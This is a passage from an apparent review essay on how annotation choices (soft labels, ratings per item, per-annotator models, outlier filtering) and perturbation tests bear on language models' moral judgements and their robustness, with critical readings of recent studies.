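*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people systematically disagree, the correct training target is the share of votes each answer received, which a majority label distorts. On this view, soft labels have their known benefits, such as better-calibrated confidence, because they give the model the correct target.

The evidence from tasks related to moral judgement is more mixed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a premise unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the subtlest ones, and majority voting tended to mark these as absent. A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of them, compared with 60.8% for a model trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole difference.

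*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that neither soft labels nor training on individual annotators clearly changed the overall score in any of 16 comparisons. Both methods mainly changed which comments the model and the annotators agreed on. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better than a simple word-counting method at recognising which comments would divide people. Soft labels remove one cause of overconfidence, but a model still has to learn from the text which cases are divisive, which seems hard.

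### More cases or more judgements per case

A budget of 9,200 judgements could cover 9,200 cases once, about 3,000 cases three times, or 100 cases 92 times. The best choice depends on whether the judgements are for training a model or testing one.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) calculated how many ratings a test needs to tell a near-perfect model from a slightly worse copy. They simulated both models using patterns from real datasets of offensive and toxic comments. Five to ten ratings per case were often too few. With 1,000 cases, a test based on average error needed at least 25 ratings per case. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per case could be better than spreading them over more cases. The opposite held for a measure that only counts the cases on which one model beats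 the other.

These simulations treated all ratings as independent. But a harsh rater tends to be harsh on every case, so 1,000 ratings from ten people contain less information than 1,000 ratings from 1,000 people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by tracking raters across cases. In a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

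The best number of ratings per case again depended on the measure. On two datasets, one of them D3CODE, measures that compare the full spread of answers worked best with 40–100 ratings per case. For some measures based on the majority label, the cheapest design used one rating per case, though it sometimes needed 25,000 or more ratings in total. A third dataset seemed to need far fewer ratings per case. This could be because each comment had only five raters. One of the other datasets gave similar results when the team cut it to five raters per case.

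Both studies are about evaluation, so they don't show that training data need 100 judgements per case. For training, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that favours more cases with one label each. This fits the calculation above, in which the model learned the right share from single labels on many similar cases. A sensible design would therefore use one or two labels per case for most of the training data and have a large panel judge a few hundred test cases. Majority voting over panels of three, a common compromise, covers fewer cases with the same number of labels and doesn't measure how people divide.

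### How models handle divided cases

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on dilemmas of varying difficulty. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and 51,776 commenters' judgements of them, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked ten models, released in 2024 or early 2025, for as many verdicts as there were human ones. The gap is the difference between the share of commenters who call the conduct acceptable and the share of a model's answers that do.

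The gap was small where over 90% of commenters agreed, and it widened as agreement fell. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap was about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 30 for a panel that pooled all ten models. Even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

A program that always gave the majority's verdict would show the same pattern, with a gap of about 5 points where consensus is highest and 45 where it is lowest. The widening gap therefore shows that the models commit to one answer, which isn't necessarily a moral mistake.

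The average gap is more informative. The dilemmas are spread evenly over the levels of consensus, so a program that ignored their content and called each one acceptable exactly half the time would have an average gap of about 25 points. OpenAI's three models scored 23–25 and the panel 22, but the other seven models scored 29–34, which means they matched the split less closely than that program would.

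The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The models' ten most common values make up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common make up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appear in both lists, but autonomy accounts for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Style may explain part of this contrast, since the models were writing concise explanations for a formal prompt and the commenters were writing to a stranger on a forum. Software extracted the values from both sets of text.

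Russo and colleagues narrowed the average gap from 22 points to 8 by telling a model to weigh values sampled from those that people mention on the same topic. This is surprisingly good for a method that used only the topic of each dilemma. With 32 answers on each side, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points even for a model that answered in the true proportions on every dilemma. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the method.

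The whole comparison calls for caution. The commenters chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, and they could read one another's comments before posting, so they weren't 32 independent judges. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the posts, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one and dropped any that it still recognised as coming from the forum. Only 7.2% remained, and these may be unusual. The models also judged the rewritten posts, while the commenters had judged the originals, so details lost in rewriting could explain some of the gap.

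Whether a model should mirror a split at all is also debatable. A model that matched a 60–40 split by varying its answers would tell four users in ten that the act is wrong and the other six that it is acceptable, without telling any of them that people disagree. A single answer that reports the disagreement and the main reasons on each side would be more useful, and Russo and colleagues suggest something similar. If annotators only stand in for the designers, as in Coyne's extension model, the public's split may not matter.

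### Models that rarely hesitate

Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, describes a Penn State study in which researchers gave language models questions about kidney allocation that hundreds of people had already answered. The models almost never chose to toss a coin when that was an option, although people often expressed indecision. The models also tended to base their choices on one fact, such as a patient's drinking, whereas people balanced several. The research paper, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), first appeared in June, so the results probably describe models from that year or earlier.

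Training on majority labels could produce this kind of confidence, but the study doesn't show that it did. Training that rewards decisive answers is at least as plausible a cause.

More hesitation would not always be better. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may express indecision to avoid being responsible for the choice. Refusing to choose leaves neither patient with a kidney, whereas tossing a coin settles who gets it and treats their claims as equal. An annotation form could offer "equal claims" and "I can't decide" as separate answers, and a model could then learn when each is appropriate.

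### Modelling each annotator

A developer can train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately instead of combining the labels before training. *Learning Moral Diversity* does this with 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators labelled for the moral values each tweet expresses. A language model reads the tweet, and an added layer adjusts the prediction for each annotator. This raised the average F1 score for individual labels from 62.6 to 72.8. The improvement was about 20 points for authority and purity, on which annotators agreed less, and 7 points for fairness.

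These results show that much of the disagreement is predictable, so it can't all be random mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the model learned anyone's moral outlook. A simpler version, which only learned how readily each annotator used each label, scored 66.8. Replacing what it had learned with a count of each annotator's past labels worked about as well. Different groups of annotators also labelled different sets of tweets, so the annotator's identity may have given the model a clue about the topic.

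The method did worse when it had to produce one answer for everybody. The average of its 23 predictions matched the combined labels less closely than the predictions of a standard model trained on those labels did. One reason is that the average includes predictions for annotators who had never labelled that kind of tweet.

Individual models are therefore most useful when a developer wants to know who would object to a verdict. For the post about hijab and peace in Ahmed's project, a developer could look separately at the predictions for the Muslim annotators, but would still have to decide whose predictions should count.

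### Removing outlying judgements

Mokhberian and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove labels that look like noise. They tried two methods. One drops whole texts on which annotators disagree a lot. The other drops single judgements that don't fit the text, using the score

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the text's average distance in meaning from other texts with the same label, and *b* is its average distance from texts with the closest alternative label. A negative score means that the text looks more like texts with a different label.

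Removing the lowest-scoring judgements improved classifiers of moral values on all three datasets tested (Twitter, Reddit and news), while removing the same number at random did not. Dropping the most disputed texts clearly helped only on Twitter. In the news data, many passages had just one annotator, so they showed no disagreement even when that annotator was wrong.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the team filtered the data before splitting them into training and test sets. This removed awkward judgements from the test set too, making it easier, so any model should score higher on it. A fairer experiment would filter only the training data.

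This kind of filter can catch mistakes, such as labelling "no justice, no peace" as "degradation", and keeping such labels does nothing for moral diversity. But the filter can't distinguish a mistake from a minority's considered view. If most annotators read a post as harmless and a few recognise a threat to people like them, those few will look like outliers. Mokhberian and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adjusting the filter so that it doesn't mostly remove particular groups' judgements.

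A safer procedure would be to use the score to choose which judgements to check, then ask the annotator again without saying why. If the annotator changes the label, the original was probably a slip or a close decision. If the annotator repeats the label, the developer should keep it. Rechecking the most suspicious 5% of 10,000 judgements would take only 500 more judgements.

### What diversity-seeking training tests

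Most reinforcement-learning methods push a model towards whichever answer earns the highest reward, while diversity-seeking methods train it to produce different good answers in proportion to their rewards. One might expect diversity-seeking methods to suit moral questions, which often have more than one defensible answer.

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no clear gain from seeking diversity. It compared one diversity-seeking method, FlowRL, with four reward-maximising ones, on two small models and two sets of moral questions. FlowRL always scored higher than two of the four, but always 0.02 to 0.12 lower than the best one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

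For each question in the experiment, human experts had written a fixed list of things a good answer should or should not do, and a small model trained to imitate GPT-5's marking checked each answer against it. "Diversity" here means finding different answers that score well on the same list. The annotators never varied, so the experiment doesn't test whether their diversity matters.

The scoring left little room for answers to differ. In one dilemma, a fashion brand offers a blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. The team shows six answers, two from each of three training methods. All six weigh the same two options and recommend both an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand. If the list rewards balanced compromises like this, models trained with any of the methods will learn to produce them. To test the effect of annotators, researchers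 would have to ask people with different moral outlooks to write the lists, train a model on each, and compare the results.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Annotators can also disagree when their labels match. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new verdicts and reasons from people and models for 500 items from ETHICS. Three people judged each item, from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items.

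For the commonsense items, annotators could select one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. Overlap is the number of principles that two judges both selected, divided by the number that at least one of them selected. The table also covers duty items, in which someone gives an excuse for not doing something.

| Average overlap in principles | Commonsense | Duty |
|---|---|---|
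| Between two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Between a person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Between two of the three leading models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Machidon and colleagues rightly emphasise that people and models reach the same verdict for different reasons, but people's reasons differ almost as much from one person to another. The models' agreement with each other is more striking, so a developer who replaced three annotators with three leading models would get similar verdicts but a much narrower set of reasons.

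Some differences between people and models are systematic. In one duty item, a driver who should pay at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the duty items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

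A majority vote on the verdict hides this difference, which could affect how a model judges new cases. If the driver had said "No because I borrowed this car", the excuse would be just as irrelevant but not morally wrong, and a model that had rejected the first excuse only because of the theft might accept this one.

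## Whether a judgement survives changes of wording and context

A robust model should keep its judgement when irrelevant details change and revise it when relevant ones do. For example, a driver owes a toll whether the car is stolen or borrowed, so the model should reject both as excuses for not paying. It should accept the excuse that the toll booth was closed.

A model can keep its verdict through irrelevant edits without being able to change it when an edit matters, and vice versa. A model that answers "wrong" to every case never changes its verdict when a case is reworded, but it also condemns the driver who found the booth closed. A model that reversed its verdict after every edit would catch every change that should reverse it, but would also reverse it over a comma. Neither model is useful, yet the first would get a perfect score on a test that only reworded cases, and the second on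 a test that only made changes that should reverse the verdict.

Average accuracy doesn't show how often a model judges a case correctly under every phrasing. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of five phrasings of the same cases could get all five right in anywhere from 50% to 90% of cases. The figure is 90% if the errors always fall on the same cases, 59% (0.9⁵) if they are independent, and 50% if they never overlap.

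Counting reversals can mislead too, because a verdict changes only when the model's probability crosses a threshold. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 51% reverses if that probability falls by two points, while a model at 95% can fall by 40 points without reversing. A model trained on soft labels should stay near 50% on cases that divide people evenly, so it may reverse more often than an overconfident model trained on majority labels, even though its probabilities are better.

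### Rewritten forum posts

In the largest recent experiment, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in 11 ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Persuasive edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's jargon, in the first or third person. Four models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

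The second column of the table gives the share of unaltered posts on which three runs of the same model did not all agree. The other columns show how often an edit changed the model's usual verdict.

| Model | Unaltered, three runs | Surface | Persuasive | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
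| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The study treats the surface changes as mostly noise, since 7.5% is below 8.3%. That comparison unduly favours the models, because three runs have several chances to disagree, while each edited post has only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. With two possible verdicts, a fourth run on the unaltered post would differ from the majority of the first three only a third to two thirds as often as those three disagree. For GPT-4.1 this comes to 1.3–2.6%, well below 7.3%. For DeepSeek it is 4.5–8.9%, which could account for all the changes in its verdicts after surface edits. Trivial edits therefore seem to affect the steadier models' verdicts a little, although not every edit was trivial. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image.

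Changing the point of view altered far too many verdicts for noise to explain, but some of those changes may be justified. In the first-person version, the forum's question "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", and people can be slightly at fault without deserving the insult. The third-person version changed more verdicts (27.3%) than the first-person version (21.3%). Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an action seems.

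Across all 11 edits, 12.4% of verdicts changed. In 58% of those changes, or about 7% of all verdicts, the verdict switched between blaming and not blaming the narrator, which is the point the person asking cares about most. Changes were more common on posts where the model's answers already varied from run to run.

The study didn't ask people to judge the altered posts, so it can't show whether the models' judgements are less stable than people's. People also change their answers to contested cases when nothing has been altered, so it would be unfair to expect the models never to change theirs.

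Changing only the instructions also changed verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changed 22.5%. Giving the model the post with no instructions changed 55.0%.

The study concludes that instructions matter more than content, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. The 100 posts were split equally among four verdicts, while over half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and that verdict was the most stable. The 55.0% figure also depends on how another model sorted free-form replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed on only 66% of them.

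### Irrelevant stories and stated emotions

Another way to test the first half of robustness is to add irrelevant material to the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 images to place before moral questions, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell.

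In clear cases from MoralChoice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, adding an unpleasant story made a small Llama model 29.7 points less likely to choose the right action than with no story. But unpleasant stories lowered this probability by at most 9 points in any model compared with neutral stories. At least 20 of Llama's 29.7 points therefore came from adding a story of any kind, which looks more like disruption from the extra text than an effect of mood.

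Mood had a clearer effect on judgements of 500 situations from the Norm Bank. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Gemma-3-4B would answer "wrong" by 48.5 points compared with no story, and by 53.1 points compared with a neutral one. Effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main comparison. On longer posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the stories changed the verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

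Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen3-4B reason first also made little difference. In one case, its reasoning considered how an earlier bad experience with a roommate might influence the user's decision. A bad mood is relevant to predicting what someone will do, so the model may have been predicting the user's decision instead of answering the question the researchers intended.

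Shaw and colleagues took the idea from psychology experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute the validity of such experiments, which also measured helping rather than answers to written dilemmas. The experiments make it plausible that context shifts people's moral judgements too, but give no reason to think it shifts them as much as it shifts models' judgements.

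Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to 4,678 contested situations from Social Chemistry. For example, one version reads "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and another replaces joy with remorse. Seven models rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. For GPT-5.1 the changes were +0.12 and −0.24.

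Four people also rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' pattern, but four raters are too few to establish this. One rater accounts for nearly all of the rise with negative emotions, and the other three average a rise of only 0.04. The raters also saw all three versions of each situation, while the models rated each version separately, and this may have made the raters more consistent.

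Emotions are sometimes relevant to a moral judgement. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion, and many people would also think better of someone who regrets an action.

A second test largely avoids this problem by using groups of four nearly identical claims from ETHICS. In one group, someone expects their boyfriend to take them to dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is their birthday, because his brother has died, or because they cheated on him. The first two reasons are acceptable and the others are not. The test adds the same emotion to all four claims, so a robust model should still rate the acceptable reasons higher. Adding a negative emotion reversed the order in 20% of groups for Llama-3.1-8B but only 3% for GPT-5.1. This test is better than most because the model has to respond to the reason and ignore the mood.

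### Changes that ought to matter

In one MoralChoice dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered 302 such dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with "your family". They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. Most average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

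Context also shifted people's judgements. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, respondents were 12.2 points more likely to break the rule when family replaced strangers, 10.5 points more likely when suffering was vivid, and 8.3 points more likely when benefits were explicit. Most models responded most to explicit benefits, so Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models and people are most sensitive to different kinds of context.

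The human ranking is uncertain, however. If the participants were spread evenly over the four versions of each dilemma, each average comes from about 660 answers. The gap of 3.9 points between family and benefits then has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance could easily have produced it. For a single dilemma, with about 33 people per version, the standard error of a shift is about 12 points, as large as the average shift. This noise must be part of the reason people's and models' shifts correlate only weakly across dilemmas.

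Every alteration favoured breaking the rule, and no version added irrelevant text. Neutral stories also changed models' answers in the distractor experiment, so some of the 5–15 points may be a response to longer text rather than to a better reason.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give the clearest examples of models failing to respond to a relevant change. They took 30 scenarios from published psychology studies and altered the meaning by changing a few words, or even one letter. Each of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

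| Change | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Average size of change, all 30 scenarios | 2.20 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios, but 0.53 on the new versions. Testing only the original scenarios would have made the model look almost perfect. Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat better, falling from 0.99 to 0.64, with an average change of 1.18 points.

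Some of the new scenarios are absurd, such as offering to help a neighbour paint his dog, and people disagreed more about the new versions than about the originals. It is hard to call a model wrong in such cases. The scenarios about the beard and the prisoners are much clearer. The models are old, and a current frontier model would probably notice the difference between "shame" and "shave", though it might still miss subtler changes.

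### Delphi's qualifiers and its hybrid version

Delphi handled some qualifiers well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. But it also accepted genocide "if it creates jobs", giving job creation, a real moral consideration, far too much weight. A robust model has to weight morally relevant details correctly as well as identify them.

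Jiang and colleagues built their hybrid version of Delphi partly to correct such mistakes. It combines Delphi's verdicts on a case, its parts and its paraphrases with verdicts from ten moral rules, which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert. To apply the rules, another model lists the act's likely motives and effects, and software counts the morally loaded terms in that list. A constraint solver then decides which verdicts to keep, and a majority vote among them gives the answer.

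The solver maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *x*ᵢⱼ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if it keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it discards it, and *w*ᵢ is the verdict's weight. The second sum covers pairs of verdicts that contradict each other, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the solver has discarded at least one of the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the whole case and its paraphrases have a weight of 3. Verdicts on the parts and verdicts from rules have a weight of 1.

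Suppose Delphi labels "genocide if it creates jobs" okay but labels two paraphrases wrong, and applying the rule against killing in two ways gives "wrong" both times. If every pair of opposing verdicts counts as a contradiction, keeping all five verdicts scores 11. Discarding "okay" loses 3 points but gains 4 by removing four contradictions, which raises the score to 12. The solver therefore discards it and returns "wrong".

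Suppose that Delphi also labels one of the paraphrases "okay". The solver then reaches the best score, 13, by discarding both verdicts from the rule against killing, which leaves a two-to-one vote for "okay". Because the rules have the lowest weight, they can correct an isolated mistake but not one that Delphi repeats on a paraphrase.

Using paraphrases helps make a model's judgements robust to changes of wording. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of five phrasings and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right 99% of the time. The vote doesn't correct mistakes that the model repeats across phrasings.

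The hybrid gained 3.7 points on morally extreme queries and lost 2.0 on the Norm Bank, so it helps overall only if more than about 35% of queries are extreme (2.0 / 5.7). The comparison also favours the hybrid, because Jiang and colleagues chose queries that were hard for Delphi, and almost any system that made different mistakes would look better on them.

A newer method directly changes a model's sensitivity to context. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B on each dilemma and its altered version, and averaged the differences into a vector. Adding this vector while the model answered increased its response to that kind of context, and subtracting it reduced it. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1–3 points. The method scales the whole effect of a kind of context, so reducing the effect of family ties would weaken both unfair favouritism and the model's regard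 for legitimate parental duty.

### From narrow data to fragile judgement

The argument that narrow annotation causes these failures has three premises:

1. Narrow data contain surface cues that predict the label.
2. Models trained on such data rely on the cues.
3. Wider data break the link between cue and label, so models learn to use the details that matter.

The first premise is well supported. The telltale words in Moral Stories are one example, and forum posts and crowdworkers' examples probably contain many more such patterns, because people seldom write about unusual cases where an act sounds bad but is fine.

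There is also good evidence for the second premise. Models trained on ETHICS lost far more accuracy on its hard test than GPT-3, which had not been trained on it. The models that failed to distinguish "shame" from "shave" also seem to have relied on surface cues. However, those models had learned from enormous amounts of general text, which contains the same cues, so a narrow moral dataset is unlikely to have caused their failure.

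The third premise is the weakest, and it depends on what "wider" means. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training examples about killing carry the label "wrong". A model that ignores everything except the word "killing" is right 95% of the time. Another 100,000 examples in the same proportions leave that figure at 95%. Adding 500 matched pairs, each with one wrong and one acceptable killing, lowers it to

(950 + 500) / 2,000 = 72.5%

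and the model can now gain a lot by reading the rest of the sentence. The pairs help because they separate the cue from the verdict, which more data of the same kind would not do.

Schröder and colleagues report a result that fits this reasoning. They tested Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It was hardly more responsive to their rewordings than the original Llama (an average change of 1.25 points, compared with 1.18), and its match with people on the new versions was no better (0.61, compared with 0.64). The 160 experiments may cover few situations despite the large number of responses. Most of those responses were probably not moral judgements, so this is only indirect evidence about moral annotation.

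None of the perturbation experiments trained a model on matched pairs. Delphi's own data experiments favoured a mix of simple and compositional examples, but they measured accuracy on held-out items, not whether judgements stayed the same when the wording changed. The groups of four in ETHICS are close to what training on matched pairs would need, though Saim and Jiang used them only for testing.

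Even if the third premise is true, it supports covering more situations rather than using more varied annotators. If a thousand people from 75 countries all labelled the version in which someone shames the elder, the link between cutting off a beard and "wrong" would remain, whereas one careful annotator who labelled both versions would break it. Varied annotators could still help if they wrote the situations, because they would think of different exceptions.

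Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model on the same number of labels. The first copy would get more forum posts, the second would get the same posts labelled by more varied annotators, and the third would get matched pairs. Researchers would then test all three on unpublished cases with both relevant and irrelevant changes, and ask people to judge every version. If only the third copy improved on both kinds of change, the result would strongly support using matched pairs and leave little support for annotator variety as a source of robustness.

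### Rival explanations

When a small edit changes a scenario's meaning but not a model's verdict, the cause could be memorisation of the test items rather than reliance on surface cues. The original 30 scenarios came from published studies, and a model that had memorised the usual verdicts might repeat them for the altered versions. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and altered scenarios had a correlation of 0.99, as would be expected from memorisation. But memorisation should make verdicts too stable, so it does not explain why retelling a forum post changed a quarter of them. Those posts also date from early 2025, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

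Sensitivity to prompt format is a stronger rival explanation for the forum results. Moving the same instructions to a different place adds no moral information, yet it changed more than a fifth of verdicts in a sample that included many close calls. Wider moral annotation would probably not fix this unless the examples also came in varied formats. But format cannot explain everything, because the models still responded to context when Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three forms of question and both orders of the options.

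Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, by 1.9 percentage points. Training that rewards agreeing with the user should instead make models more supportive of a confident narrator. In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. After an assertion of innocence replaced the narrator's closing question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator.

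Sycophancy may affect judgements more in ordinary conversation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instruction to give a verdict, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this fall came from replies that gave no verdict, and the rest might reflect tact as much as a different judgement. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that requires a verdict can miss how the same model would respond to someone who only tells it the story.

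General ability is another possible explanation, especially for the effects of emotion. Qwen-3-8B's judgements shifted by more than a point in each direction and GPT-5.1's by a quarter of a point or less, and nothing suggests that better moral annotation explains the difference. But a model's size does not reliably predict how stable its judgements are. Shaw and colleagues found only a weak link between size and resistance to distractors, and the larger Gemma model was more sensitive than the smaller one.
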